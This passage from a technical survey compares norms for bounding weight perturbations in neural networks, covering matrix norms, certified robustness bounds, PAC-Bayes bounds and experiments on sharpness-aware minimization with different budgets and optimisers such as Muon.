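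Cheng and colleagues kept the elementwise budget but used much larger changes. They compared pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap, which would happen about half the time by chance. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalization, with the length of the weight vector as the complexity measure, the rate was 49.5% when they measured sharpness as the curvature at the weights. It fell to 3.4% when they instead measured the average rise in loss after adding noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. Whether they used average or worst-case curvature usually made much less difference.

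These results are more encouraging than those of Andriushchenko and colleagues, but Cheng and colleagues tested something different. They predicted the generalization gap rather than test error, used two measures at once, and left out pairs of networks that the two measures ranked differently. Even so, for a WideResNet without batch normalization, every combination of two measures they tried was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

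Another approach replaces weight size with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to each weight. In theory, this makes sharpness independent of how the network is parameterized. According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), the approximation that is feasible to compute still changes when layers are rescaled, but much less than ordinary sharpness does.

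Cheng and colleagues point out that transformations other than rescaling can also change the weights without changing the function. For example, an attention layer uses two of its weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both in the same way does not affect the output. A rotation can turn the pair of weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). A relative elementwise budget allows no change to the second weight before this rotation but allows one afterwards. A fixed $L_2$ budget allows equivalent changes before and after a rotation, because rotating a change does not alter its length, but this does not hold for rescaling.

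## Matrix norms and provable limits on damage

Shuffling the entries of a change to one layer can greatly alter its effect on the network, but it leaves the $L_0$ count and the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms the same, because these depend only on the sizes of the entries. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, so adding $D$ to that matrix moves the layer's output by $Dx$. How large $Dx$ can be depends on the pattern of entries in $D$ as well as their sizes. Matrix norms depend on this pattern too, and some can also be used to prove that no change within a given budget can alter a prediction.

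### Four matrix norms

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$D=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along the unit vector $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along the unit vector $u_i$. The vectors $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

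| Norm | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral, $\|D\|_{\rm sp}$ | largest singular value | the furthest $D$ can move the output for an input of length 1 |
| Frobenius, $\|D\|_F$ | square root of the sum of squared singular values | the $L_2$ norm of the entries |
| Nuclear, $\|D\|_*$ | sum of the singular values | the dual of the spectral norm |
| Induced infinity, $\|D\|_{\rm row}$ | largest sum of absolute entries in any row | the most any single output can move if no input exceeds 1 in size |

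The spectral, Frobenius and nuclear norms of a matrix are the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ norms of its singular values. For a matrix of rank $r$, the Frobenius norm is therefore at least the spectral norm and at most $\sqrt r$ times it.

The table below shows changes that add 0.001 or −0.001 to each entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. The third column uses a Hadamard pattern, an arrangement of signs that puts all the rows of the change at right angles to one another.

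| Norm | All signs the same | Random signs | Hadamard pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest entry ($L_\infty$) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Frobenius ($L_2$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induced infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spectral | 1 | about 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear | 1 | about 27 | 32 |

With equal signs, the matrix has rank one, and an input of length 1 with all entries equal moves the output by 1 because the terms in every row add up instead of cancelling. With random signs, no input can line up closely with more than a few rows at once, and the spectral norm is only about $2\times0.001\times\sqrt{1000}\approx0.06$. The induced infinity norm is the same in both cases because it is the largest sum of absolute values in any single row.

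For an input in a random direction, the average squared movement of the output is $\|D\|_F^2/1000$ for all three changes, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.03. So the Frobenius norm describes the effect on a typical random input, while the spectral norm describes the effect on the worst one.

Unlike random directions, the inputs to a real layer after a ReLU are never negative, so they have a large component along the direction in which all entries are equal. If the signals before the ReLU are Gaussian, the weight change with equal signs moves the output by about 0.56 times the length of the input, 18 times as far as the change with random signs.

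Gradient-based attacks tend to produce such patterns. For a single example, the gradient of the loss for one layer is $\delta z^{\top}$, where $z$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The matrix of its signs also has rank one, so a single-step $L_\infty$ attack on one example produces a change whose spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm. Averaging the gradient over many examples weakens the pattern but doesn't necessarily remove it. This may partly explain why Sun and colleagues found that random signs did no harm to ResNet-34, while a shift of the same size using the gradient's signs was ruinous.

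### The worst change under a spectral budget

Let the gradient for one layer be $G=\sum_i s_i u_i v_i^{\top}$. To first order, a change $D$ raises the loss by the sum of the products of matching entries in $G$ and $D$, which equals

$$\sum_i s_i\,(u_i^{\top} D\,v_i).$$

If the spectral norm of $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then $D$ turns each unit vector $v_i$ into a vector no longer than $\varepsilon$, so no bracket can exceed $\varepsilon$. The rise is therefore at most $\varepsilon\sum_i s_i$, or $\varepsilon\|G\|_*$. The attacker reaches this limit with

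$$D=\varepsilon\sum_i u_i v_i^{\top},$$

which keeps the gradient's directions, sets all its nonzero singular values to one and multiplies the result by $\varepsilon$. Zhong and colleagues point out that this solution need not be unique. If the gradient has less than full rank, the attacker can also make changes in directions that the gradient ignores, and these have no first-order effect.

Suppose the gradient has singular values 3 and 1 and the budget is 0.1.

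| Budget | Singular values of the worst change | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.1, 0 | 0.3 |
| Frobenius | 0.095, 0.032 | 0.316 |
| Spectral | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 |

The rank-one change in the top row also has a spectral norm of 0.1. It moves the output for an input along $v_1$ as far as the change in the bottom row does, so the two have the same worst-case effect on the layer. The bottom one raises the loss more because it also moves the outputs for inputs along $v_2$. This additional movement doesn't increase the spectral norm, but it raises the Frobenius norm from 0.1 to 0.141.

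With a single example, the gradient has rank one, so the three budgets give the same worst change. The choice of budget matters when the attacker wants to damage predictions for many inputs together. In a layer with 1,000 equal singular values, the full-rank change causes 1,000 times as much first-order damage as the rank-one change at the same spectral norm.

Computing singular values at every training step is slow, so Zhong and colleagues use three rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which pushes the singular values towards one using matrix multiplications. The resulting perturbations improved accuracy in their training runs. For convolutions, they use the matrix that acts on one patch of the image. Its spectral norm can understate the effect on the whole layer. A pixel can fall within nine overlapping 3 by 3 patches, so the spectral norm of the full convolution can be up to three times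 as large.

### Combining the layers

A spectral budget applies to one matrix, and a network has many. Zhong and colleagues describe a general way to combine them. Measure the change $D_l$ in each layer $l$ by that layer's own norm, then take an $L_r$ norm of the results:

$$\Big(\sum_l \|D_l\|^{\,r}\Big)^{1/r}\le\varepsilon .$$

With $r=1$ the layers share a single budget. With $r=\infty$ only the largest layer change counts, so each layer can use the full budget. By the same duality as before, the first-order damage is $\varepsilon$ times the $L_q$ norm of the layers' dual gradient norms, where $1/r+1/q=1$. Suppose three layers have dual gradient norms of 3, 1 and 1, and the budget is 0.1.

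| Rule | Budget spent on each layer | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum ($r=1$) | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.3 |
| Root of summed squares ($r=2$) | 0.090, 0.030, 0.030 | 0.332 |
| Maximum ($r=\infty$) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 |

The familiar norms already include a rule for combining layers. The $L_2$ norm combines the layers' Frobenius norms with $r=2$, and $L_\infty$ takes the maximum of the layers' largest entries. The layerwise relative budget of Wu and colleagues also uses a maximum, since each layer has its own limit.

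The rule for combining layer norms matters most when we compare networks of different depths. If a network has 100 layers with equal dual gradient norms, an attacker can do 100 times the single-layer damage when the bound is on the maximum of the layer norms, 10 times when it is on the root of their summed squares, and no more than the single-layer damage when it is on their sum.

Biases and normalization weights are not matrices that map one layer to the next, so they need a separate norm. Zhong and colleagues use $L_2$ for them, with its own scaling factor because the two norms measure size in different units. That factor is a free choice, and it could have a large effect on an attack because normalization layers were sensitive in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

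### Following an error through the network

Attacks give only lower bounds on the worst-case damage, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. The usual starting point is the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. If no permitted change to the weights can reduce a positive margin to zero, the prediction stays correct.

Tsai and colleagues derive such a bound for an $L_\infty$ budget by following the error from layer to layer. Suppose each weight in layer $N$ can move by up to $\varepsilon$, and the input to that layer is $z$. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of the entries of $z$, so it moves by at most $\varepsilon\|z\|_1$. A ReLU never enlarges a difference. A later matrix $W$ can multiply the largest error by at most $\|W\|_{\rm row}$. Finally, the gap between two class scores depends on the difference between two rows of the last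 matrix, $c_i$ and $c_j$. The gap therefore changes by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|z\|_1\;\Big(\prod\|W\|_{\rm row}\Big)\;\|c_i-c_j\|_1 ,$$

where the product covers the layers between the changed one and the last. If the changed layer is the last one, both rows can move, and the limit is $2\varepsilon\|z\|_1$.

In a small example, let the input be $(1,\,0.5)$ and the first matrix the identity, so the first layer outputs 1 and 0.5. The second matrix has rows $(1,-0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,1)$, so the second layer outputs 0.75 and 1. If the two classes have score weights $(1,\,0.5)$ and $(0,-0.5)$, their scores are 1.25 and −0.5, and the margin is 1.75.

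Now let the attacker move each first-layer weight by up to $\varepsilon$.

1. Each first-layer output moves by at most $1.5\varepsilon$.
2. Both rows of the second matrix have absolute entries that sum to 1.5, so the error grows to at most $2.25\varepsilon$.
3. The two sets of score weights differ by $(1,1)$, so the margin falls by at most $4.5\varepsilon$.

The bound guarantees that the prediction stays the same for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.39, but the prediction does not change until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.67. The gap arises because the bound assumes that every error has the most harmful sign at every unit, whereas the first layer's second output lowers one second-layer unit and raises the other, and these effects partly cancel.

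That slack multiplies across layers. Suppose a network has ten layers of 1,000 units, with random weights whose standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{1000}$, so that multiplying by one of the matrices roughly preserves the length of a typical vector. The largest row sum in such a matrix is about 27, so ten of them multiply the bound by about $2\times10^{14}$. The row sums grow with the square root of the width, and their product grows exponentially with depth. The factor $\|z\|_1$ also grows with width, but this growth is real, because an $L_\infty$ attacker can change more weights in a wider layer.

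Tsai and colleagues extend the result to changes in every layer at once, but the extension as stated is not quite right. It uses the largest total signal an attacker can produce in each layer, and assumes the attacker produces it by raising every weight by $\varepsilon$ (or, in the first layer, by moving each weight by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its input's sign). This assumption can fail when some weights are negative. Suppose the input is 1, the two first-layer weights are both 1, the second-layer weights are 1 and −1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Raising every weight gives a second-layer signal of $1.1\times1.1-0.9\times1.1=0.22$. Lowering the second first-layer weight and raising the rest gives $1.1\times1.1-0.9\times0.9=0.40$. If two classes both start with a weight of zero on this signal, the attacker can open a gap of 0.08 between their scores, but the theorem's bound is only 0.044.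 Tracking the lowest and highest possible value of each unit would give a valid but looser bound. The single-layer result does not have this problem.

A loose bound can still help as a training penalty. Tsai and colleagues trained small handwritten-digit classifiers with the margin bound and the matrix norms added to the loss, then attacked them with 200 gradient steps at a range of $L_\infty$ budgets. The best of these networks had about twice the area under its curve of accuracy against budget as the ordinary network.

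In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), Weng and colleagues instead compute a certified region, a set of weight changes that provably leave the network's prediction on a given input unchanged. Tsai and colleagues note that this requires an additional optimisation step and more computation than their formula. The certified radius is a lower limit on the smallest harmful change, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. If the two limits are far apart, either the certificate is loose or the attack is weak.

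### Spectral norms and PAC-Bayes bounds

The same argument works with lengths instead of largest entries. Let the input have length at most $B$, and let $r_l=\|D_l\|_{\rm sp}/\|W_l\|_{\rm sp}$ be the relative change in layer $l$. At each layer, the perturbed matrix stretches the existing error by at most $(1+r_l)\|W_l\|_{\rm sp}$, and the change itself adds at most $r_l\|W_l\|_{\rm sp}$ times the length of the unperturbed signal. Adding these up over the layers gives

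$$\|f_{w+a}(x)-f_w(x)\|_2\;\le\;B\,\prod_l\|W_l\|_{\rm sp}\,\Big[\prod_l(1+r_l)-1\Big],$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the list of class scores. If none of the $r_l$ exceeds one divided by the number of layers, the bracket is at most $e\sum_l r_l$, with $e\approx2.718$. That is the form in which Neyshabur and colleagues use the lemma.

The budget here is relative, so multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing another by 10 does not change the bound.

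If the scores move by a distance $t$, the margin shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,t$. For a ten-layer network with an input of length 1, a margin of 1 and a spectral norm of 1 in every layer, the lemma guarantees that the prediction stays the same as long as each layer changes by less than about 5.5% of its spectral norm. If every layer instead has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is 1,024, and the allowed change at the same margin falls to 0.007%.

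The random matrices in the earlier example have spectral norms of about 2 at any width, so the spectral bound does not grow with width as the row sums do. Over ten layers, the bound grows by a factor of about 1,000 instead of $2\times10^{14}$. It still grows exponentially with depth unless the spectral norms are close to 1.

The lemma's main use has been in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a network's error on new data according to how much random noise its weights can tolerate. As Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, restate the argument, the noise must have at least an even chance of moving every score by less than a quarter of the margin $\gamma$ on all inputs. Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ in a matrix of width $h$ has a Frobenius norm of about $sh$ but a spectral norm of only about $2s\sqrt h$. At a width of 1,000, measuring the noise by its spectral norm lets the proof use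 about 16 times as much of it. For a network with $d$ layers and $m$ training examples, the error on new data then exceeds the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$ by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi+\ln(dm/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}},\qquad \Phi=\prod_l\|W_l\|_{\rm sp}^2\,\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_{\rm sp}^2},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, prove nearly the same result for other nonlinear functions besides the ReLU and extend it to networks under attack through their inputs.

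The value of this bound is too large to be informative for ordinary networks. With ten layers of 1,000 units, $B=\gamma=1$, spectral norms of exactly 1 and singular values distributed as in a random matrix, the expression falls below 1 only with more than two billion training examples, even ignoring the unknown constant in front, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The bound may still be useful for ranking networks, and Farnia and colleagues report that its spectral term correlated with generalization in their experiments.

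Earlier versions of the proof also assume that the noise in different weights is independent. Jin and colleagues drop this assumption and obtain a bound that depends on the correlations. In the 1,000 by 1,000 example, going from independent signs to perfectly correlated ones raises the spectral norm from 0.06 to 1.

### The smallest change that alters an output

Evans and Tanner start from the opposite end and look for the smallest change to a layer that produces a chosen output. Collect the inputs that reach the layer as the columns of a matrix $R$, and the required movements of the layer's outputs as the columns of a matrix $M$. The change must satisfy $DR=M$, and the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm is

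$$D=M R^{\dagger},$$

where $R^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$, which inverts each nonzero singular value. If no exact solution exists, the formula gives the closest fit. For a single input $z$ and a required movement $m$, it reduces to

$$D=\frac{m\,z^{\top}}{\|z\|_2^2},\qquad \|D\|_F=\frac{\|m\|_2}{\|z\|_2}.$$

An attacker can use a smaller weight change when the signal into the layer is strong. The change must be large if the attacker wants different outputs for two inputs that give the layer almost the same signal. Altering the outputs for only a few inputs while preserving the rest takes a low-rank change, since its rank cannot exceed the number of altered inputs.

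The theorem covers only the Frobenius norm, but for a single input, the rank-one change is also the smallest under the spectral and nuclear norms. Any $D$ with $Dz=m$ must have a spectral norm of at least $\|m\|_2/\|z\|_2$, and the rank-one change has exactly that norm. For an $L_\infty$ budget, Hölder's inequality gives a minimum of $\|m\|_\infty/\|z\|_1$. For example, if a layer's input has 1,000 entries, all equal to 1, moving one output by 1 requires a Frobenius norm of at least about 0.032 and an $L_\infty$ norm of at least 0.001. The same change achieves both minimums.

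To find $m$, Evans and Tanner have to run the later layers backwards from the chosen output, so they assume that those layers are invertible near the current signal. ReLU and pooling layers often aren't invertible. In that case, one can pick any of the many signals that lead to the chosen output, but the formula then gives only an upper limit on the smallest change. There is no such formula for changes to several layers together. Evans and Tanner prove only that allowing more layers to change never increases the minimum.

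They tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. For one point, the predicted minimum change ranged from 0.104 in the fourth layer to 0.421 in the first. They then trained one layer at a time to misclassify the point, with a penalty on the size of the change. With a moderate penalty, this worked only for the last two layers, with changes 6% and 7% above the predicted minimum. With a light penalty, it worked for all five, with changes 1.3 to 3.9 times the minimum.

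No successful change was smaller than predicted, but this was not certain in advance for the earlier layers. The formula gives the smallest weight change that produces one particular wrong output, in which the right class's score falls by slightly more than half the margin and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. Because the layers between the changed weights and the output are nonlinear, a different wrong output might require a smaller change. For the last layer, this equal split does give the smallest change that alters the prediction.

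### A margin bound for any $L_p$ norm

Evans and Tanner's second result covers changes to any number of layers and every $L_p$ norm with $p\ge1$. Let $\Lambda$ be a Lipschitz constant, a number such that the scores never move by more than $\Lambda$ times the change in the weights, with both measured in the $L_p$ norm. A change $a$ can alter the prediction only if

$$\gamma\;\le\;2^{(p-1)/p}\,\Lambda\,\|a\|_p .$$

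The factor is 1 for $L_1$, $\sqrt2$ for $L_2$ and 2 in the limit of $L_\infty$. It is the most that the gap between two scores can shrink when the vector of changes to all the scores has norm 1. The formula does not explicitly include the network's width or depth, and the only difficult part is finding $\Lambda$.

For a change to one layer of a purely linear network, $\Lambda$ under $L_2$ is at most the length of the signal entering that layer times the spectral norm of the product of all later matrices. The spectral norm of a product can be far below the product of the spectral norms, because the directions that one matrix stretches most are rarely those that the next one stretches most. For ten independent random matrices of the kind used above, the spectral norm of the product is about 5, while the product of the separate norms is 1,024. Exponential growth with depth is therefore a worst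 case, and some networks stay far below it. In a ten-layer linear network, Evans and Tanner found that the changes needed to alter a label followed the same trend across layers as the bound and never fell below it.

This shortcut is not valid in general with a ReLU between the layers, because the ReLU can undo the cancellation that occurs when the two matrices are multiplied directly. One then has to go back to separate norms or estimate $\Lambda$ some other way.

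For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Evans and Tanner estimated $\Lambda$ from the slopes of the scores at the trained weights. For one image, the estimate was about 564 and the margin was 2.55, so under the bound the prediction stays the same for weight changes up to 0.0032 in $L_2$ norm. They then pruned the network by setting its smallest weights to zero.

| Share of weights pruned | $L_2$ size of the change | Margin afterwards | Protected by the bound |
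|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 2.55 | yes |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 2.55 | no |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 1.23 | no |
| 17% | 0.0914 | −2.83 | no |

The prediction survived a change with 23 times the norm that the bound guarantees is safe, and failed at 29 times. The bound looks quite tight in percentages, with safety guaranteed at 10% pruning and failure at 17%, because pruning removes the smallest weights first and the size of the change rises steeply over this range. Pruning is not a worst-case change, so the gap reflects both the looseness of the bound and the mildness of the test. A deliberate attack on the same image would help separate the two.

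The protection is also only an estimate. A guarantee needs a $\Lambda$ that holds everywhere in the norm ball, but the slopes could be steeper a short distance from the trained weights. This is a serious concern in deep networks with normalization layers, where the true $\Lambda$ can be extremely large.

Evans and Tanner also applied both results to Phi-2, a small language model from 2023. For the first result, they used a linear approximation of the later layers. They asked how far they could reduce the rank of a weight matrix, which starts at 2,560, before the outputs changed. The linear approximation gave a limit of about 1,900 and the margin bound gave about 2,100. These are surprisingly close for two such different calculations.

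### Carrying a guarantee from one norm to another

A guarantee proved under one norm always implies one under the others, but often a very weak one. Suppose a network provably withstands every change to a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix with a spectral norm of up to 0.1. It then also withstands every change with a Frobenius norm of up to 0.1, because the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, however, the guarantee covers shifts of only up to 0.0001 per weight, because shifting every weight by the same amount produces a change whose spectral norm is 1,000 times that amount. If the signs of the shifts were random, shifts of up to about 0.0016 per weight would almost always stay within the guarantee.

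In the other direction, a Frobenius guarantee of 0.1 gives a spectral guarantee of only 0.0032, because a full-rank change can have a Frobenius norm $\sqrt{1000}$ times its spectral norm. For a change of rank 8, the factor is at most $\sqrt8$, or about 2.8. For rank-one changes, such as the smallest changes that alter a single output, the two norms are equal. Converting a guarantee between these norms is therefore nearly useless unless the change is known to have low rank.

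It is better, where possible, to prove the guarantee for the right set from the start. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, do this for a model's last layer. Their aim is to advise people whom a model has turned down, for example for a loan, on changes that would lead to acceptance even if the lender replaced the model with another that fits the data almost as well. They approximate the set of such models by an ellipsoid around the trained weights $w$, in which a change $a$ satisfies $\tfrac12a^{\top}Ha\le\varepsilon$. Here $H$ is the Hessian and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted rise in loss. For an input $z$ to the last layer, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid can give is exactly

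$$w\cdot z-\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,z^{\top}H^{-1}z}.$$

This is the dual norm again, with a norm that charges more for changes in directions of high curvature.

The formula shows how much a conversion would loosen the bound. If the curvature is the same in all directions, the ellipsoid is an ordinary $L_2$ ball of some radius $\rho$, and the score can fall by up to $\rho\|z\|_2$. A method that handles only $L_\infty$ budgets has to enclose the ball in a cube, within which the score can fall by up to $\rho\|z\|_1$. With $k$ inputs of equal size, that overstates the fall by a factor of $\sqrt k$, or about 32 for 1,000 inputs. If the curvatures instead differ by a factor of 10,000, the ellipsoid is 100 times as long in one direction as in another, and neither a ball nor a cube fits it well.

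Turbal and colleagues compared their ellipsoid method with one that limits each weight to an interval, as an $L_\infty$ budget does, and tested whether each method's advice still worked after retraining. On one credit dataset, the advice from both methods always did, and the average change required of applicants was 3.53 with the ellipsoid and 4.00 with the intervals. On another, the two methods performed about equally. These differences are far smaller than the dimension factor, but Turbal and colleagues tuned each method's budget on validation data instead of converting one budget into the other, so the interval method never had to cover the whole ellipsoid.

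## Which norm works best in training

The norm used to bound weight changes determines which norm of the gradient training keeps small. To first order, the worst change in a norm ball raises the loss by the ball's radius times the gradient's dual norm, so minimising the highest loss in the ball is like minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on that dual norm. Training against $L_2$ changes penalises the gradient's $L_2$ norm, and training against $L_\infty$ changes penalises its $L_1$ norm. Bounding each layer's change separately in the spectral norm penalises the sum of the nuclear norms of the layers' gradients.

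Training against $L_2$ changes mainly lowers the steepest slopes, while training against $L_\infty$ changes puts equal pressure on all of them, including the millions that are already almost flat. For the gradient $(3,1,1,1)$, lowering the steepest slope by 0.1 reduces the $L_2$ penalty by $0.086\varepsilon$, but lowering a gentle slope by 0.1 reduces it by only $0.028\varepsilon$. Either improvement reduces the $L_1$ penalty, which comes from $L_\infty$ changes, by $0.1\varepsilon$.

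SAM reduces the penalty without computing it. The gradient at the perturbed weights is approximately $g+Ha$, where $H$ is the Hessian. With $a=\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, the extra term $Ha$ is the gradient of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. With $a=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, it is the gradient of $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, as long as no component of $g$ is zero.

The approximation omits how the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Foret and colleagues dropped the term for this effect to save computation, then trained a small WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without it. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and diverged near the end. The network trained without the term had lower test error, but the researchers could not explain why.

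A stronger attack during training did not help much either. When Foret and colleagues used five gradient steps instead of one, the estimated sharpness at the end of training was 2.26 rather than 0.17, but the test error on CIFAR-10 was still 2.77%. On CIFAR-100, the test error fell slightly, from 16.72% to 16.60%. So the best norm for training need not be the one that gives the most damaging attack, and it has to be found by training networks and comparing them.

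### L2 against L-infinity

SAM uses an $L_2$ budget partly because Foret and colleagues prove their generalization bound for that norm, but the theorem can't justify preferring $L_2$ in practice. Under this bound, the error on new data is at most the highest training loss in an $L_2$ ball plus a term that grows with the length of the weight vector relative to the radius. Their proof shows that this term exceeds 1 unless the radius is large enough, and a bound above 1 is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. For a WideResNet with 36.5 million weights and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the radius would have to be more than 13 times the length of the weight vector, but the usual radius is 0.05.

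The empirical support in the same paper is one experiment, in which Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with $L_2$ perturbations, $L_\infty$ perturbations and random perturbations of fixed $L_2$ length. The gradient-based perturbations did better than the random ones, and $L_2$ gave the highest test accuracy. They left out $L_1$, which would perturb only one weight. Their main text calls $L_2$ "typically optimal", which is a broad claim to base on one architecture and one dataset. Anyone repeating the experiment should use the $L_2$ formula from the main text, $a=\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, because the appendix prints the squared norm in the denominator, which would make the perturbation grow as the gradient shrinks.

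Zhang and colleagues found $L_2$ better for ResNet-101 on image classification and object detection, and $L_\infty$ better for Transformers on both translation tasks. Their defence takes several attack steps and minimises the average loss over the original weights and the perturbed weights after each step. They give scores for both norms only for German–English translation, where they searched for the best number of steps and the best budget under each norm.

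| Training method, German–English | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.32 |
| Their defence, best $L_2$ setting | 35.41 |
| SAM with an $L_\infty$ budget | 35.53 |
| Their defence, best $L_\infty$ setting | 35.88 |

The scores of three ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 0.13, so the gain from the $L_2$ defence could be chance, but the gain from the $L_\infty$ defence is probably real. The table of settings also lists one configuration twice, with scores of 35.69 and 35.83, which suggests that differences of about 0.1 mean little.

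The best budgets were 0.4 under $L_2$ and 0.0006 under $L_\infty$. With about 36.7 million weights, the $L_\infty$ budget allows a change with an $L_2$ length of up to about 3.6, nine times the $L_2$ budget. But an $L_\infty$ change to this network had to be about 13 times as long as an $L_2$ change to do the same damage, so the two budgets are roughly similar in severity. A badly chosen budget therefore doesn't obviously explain the poor result under $L_2$.

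Averaging over several attacks mattered almost as much as the norm. SAM with an $L_\infty$ budget, which uses one attack, gained only 0.21 over ordinary training. In a different study of the same translation task, ordinary SAM, which has an $L_2$ budget, raised the score by 0.27, from 34.56 to 34.83. The training recipes differ, but these two results don't suggest that translation models need an $L_\infty$ budget.

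### Relative budgets and normalization layers

That second translation result comes from Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023), who mostly studied image classifiers in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*. They compared several versions of SAM, including some with elementwise relative budgets under $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. They ran each version twice. In one run they perturbed all the weights, and in the other only the scales and shifts in the normalization layers, which are typically about 0.1% of the weights. The optimiser still trained every weight in both runs.

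The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the elementwise versions. Müller and colleagues trained the vision transformers (ViTs) with the optimiser AdamW and the other networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

| Network and dataset | No perturbation | All weights, $L_2$ | All weights, $L_\infty$ | Normalization only, $L_2$ | Normalization only, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 72.82 | 75.05 | 75.36 | 76.25 | 76.10 |
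| ResNeXt, CIFAR-100 | 80.16 | 81.26 | 81.02 | 82.30 | 82.38 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.71 | 82.38 | 83.25 | 83.67 | 84.14 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 63.79 | 65.74 | 65.11 | 71.09 | 68.11 |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-100 | 64.37 | 66.98 | 66.55 | 70.31 | 69.19 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.03 | 77.65 | 77.45 | 77.82 | 77.82 |

In every row, restricting the perturbation to the normalization layers improved accuracy under both norms, and this usually mattered more than the choice of norm. It also raised the accuracy of ordinary SAM with a fixed $L_2$ budget from 83.11% to 84.19% on the WideResNet. One exception was ImageNet with a layerwise $L_2$ budget, where perturbing all the weights gave 78.14%, the best result for that network, and perturbing only the normalization layers gave 77.87%.

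Small details of the budget can matter as much as the norm. The elementwise $L_2$ version in the table treats biases like other weights and leaves out the small constant that Kwon and colleagues add to each weight's size. With all weights perturbed, their original version scored 83.67% on the WideResNet, 1.3 points above the version in the table, which is enough to move $L_2$ from below $L_\infty$ to slightly above it.

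The two norms also spread the perturbation differently across the network. A normalization scale of 1 moves 50 times as far as a convolution weight of 0.02 under relative $L_\infty$, but 2,500 times as far under relative $L_2$ if the loss has the same slope in both. Müller and colleagues suspect that the relative $L_2$ version therefore perturbed mainly the normalization layers. When they left those layers out of the perturbation, accuracy dropped sharply under relative $L_2$ and hardly changed under relative $L_\infty$, which fits this explanation.

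The benefit depends on which weights are perturbed, not just how many. On the WideResNet, perturbing a random 0.05% of the weights gave 80.97%, about the same as no perturbation. Choosing the same number of weights by their estimated Fisher information gave 83.14%, and perturbing the normalization weights, which are also about 0.05% of that network, gave 84.19%.

### The spectral norm and the Muon optimiser

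Zhong and colleagues asked whether SAM improves when its perturbation accounts for the matrix structure of the weights. They also varied the optimiser, which turns the gradient at the perturbed weights into an update. One optimiser they used was Muon, now common in training large language models. Muon keeps a running average of each matrix's gradients, sets the average's nonzero singular values to approximately one, and subtracts a multiple of the result from the weights to lower the loss. The worst change under a spectral budget is built similarly from the gradient, but is added to the weights to raise the loss.

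The experiments used two ImageNet classifiers, a ViT-Small trained for 300 epochs and a ResNet-50 trained for 120, with three random seeds for each method. A control on ResNet-50 gave each layer its own $L_2$ budget, to separate the effect of the spectral norm from that of budgeting layer by layer. The table shows average validation accuracy in per cent.

| Perturbation | ViT, AdamW | ViT, Muon | ResNet, SGD | ResNet, Muon |
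|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.26 | 74.95 | 77.35 | 77.05 |
| $L_2$, whole network | 79.17 | 79.97 | 77.99 | 77.84 |
| $L_2$, per layer | – | – | 77.67 | 77.49 |
| Spectral, per layer | 78.71 | 80.23 | 77.77 | 78.55 |

With Muon, the spectral perturbation beat the $L_2$ one on both networks, by 0.26 and 0.71 points. With AdamW or SGD, the $L_2$ perturbation did better, by 0.46 and 0.22 points. Only the leads with Muon are large compared with the variation between seeds, so the results from three seeds do not show that the spectral norm is worse with AdamW or SGD, only that it has no visible advantage.

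In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the amount the $L_2$ perturbation added depended little on the optimiser. It added 4.9 and 5.0 points on the transformer, and 0.6 and 0.8 on the ResNet. The spectral perturbation added 4.5 points with AdamW and 5.3 with Muon on the transformer, and 0.4 with SGD and 1.5 with Muon on the ResNet. It beat the $L_2$ perturbation only with Muon, so tests with only AdamW and SGD would have given no reason to use the spectral norm.

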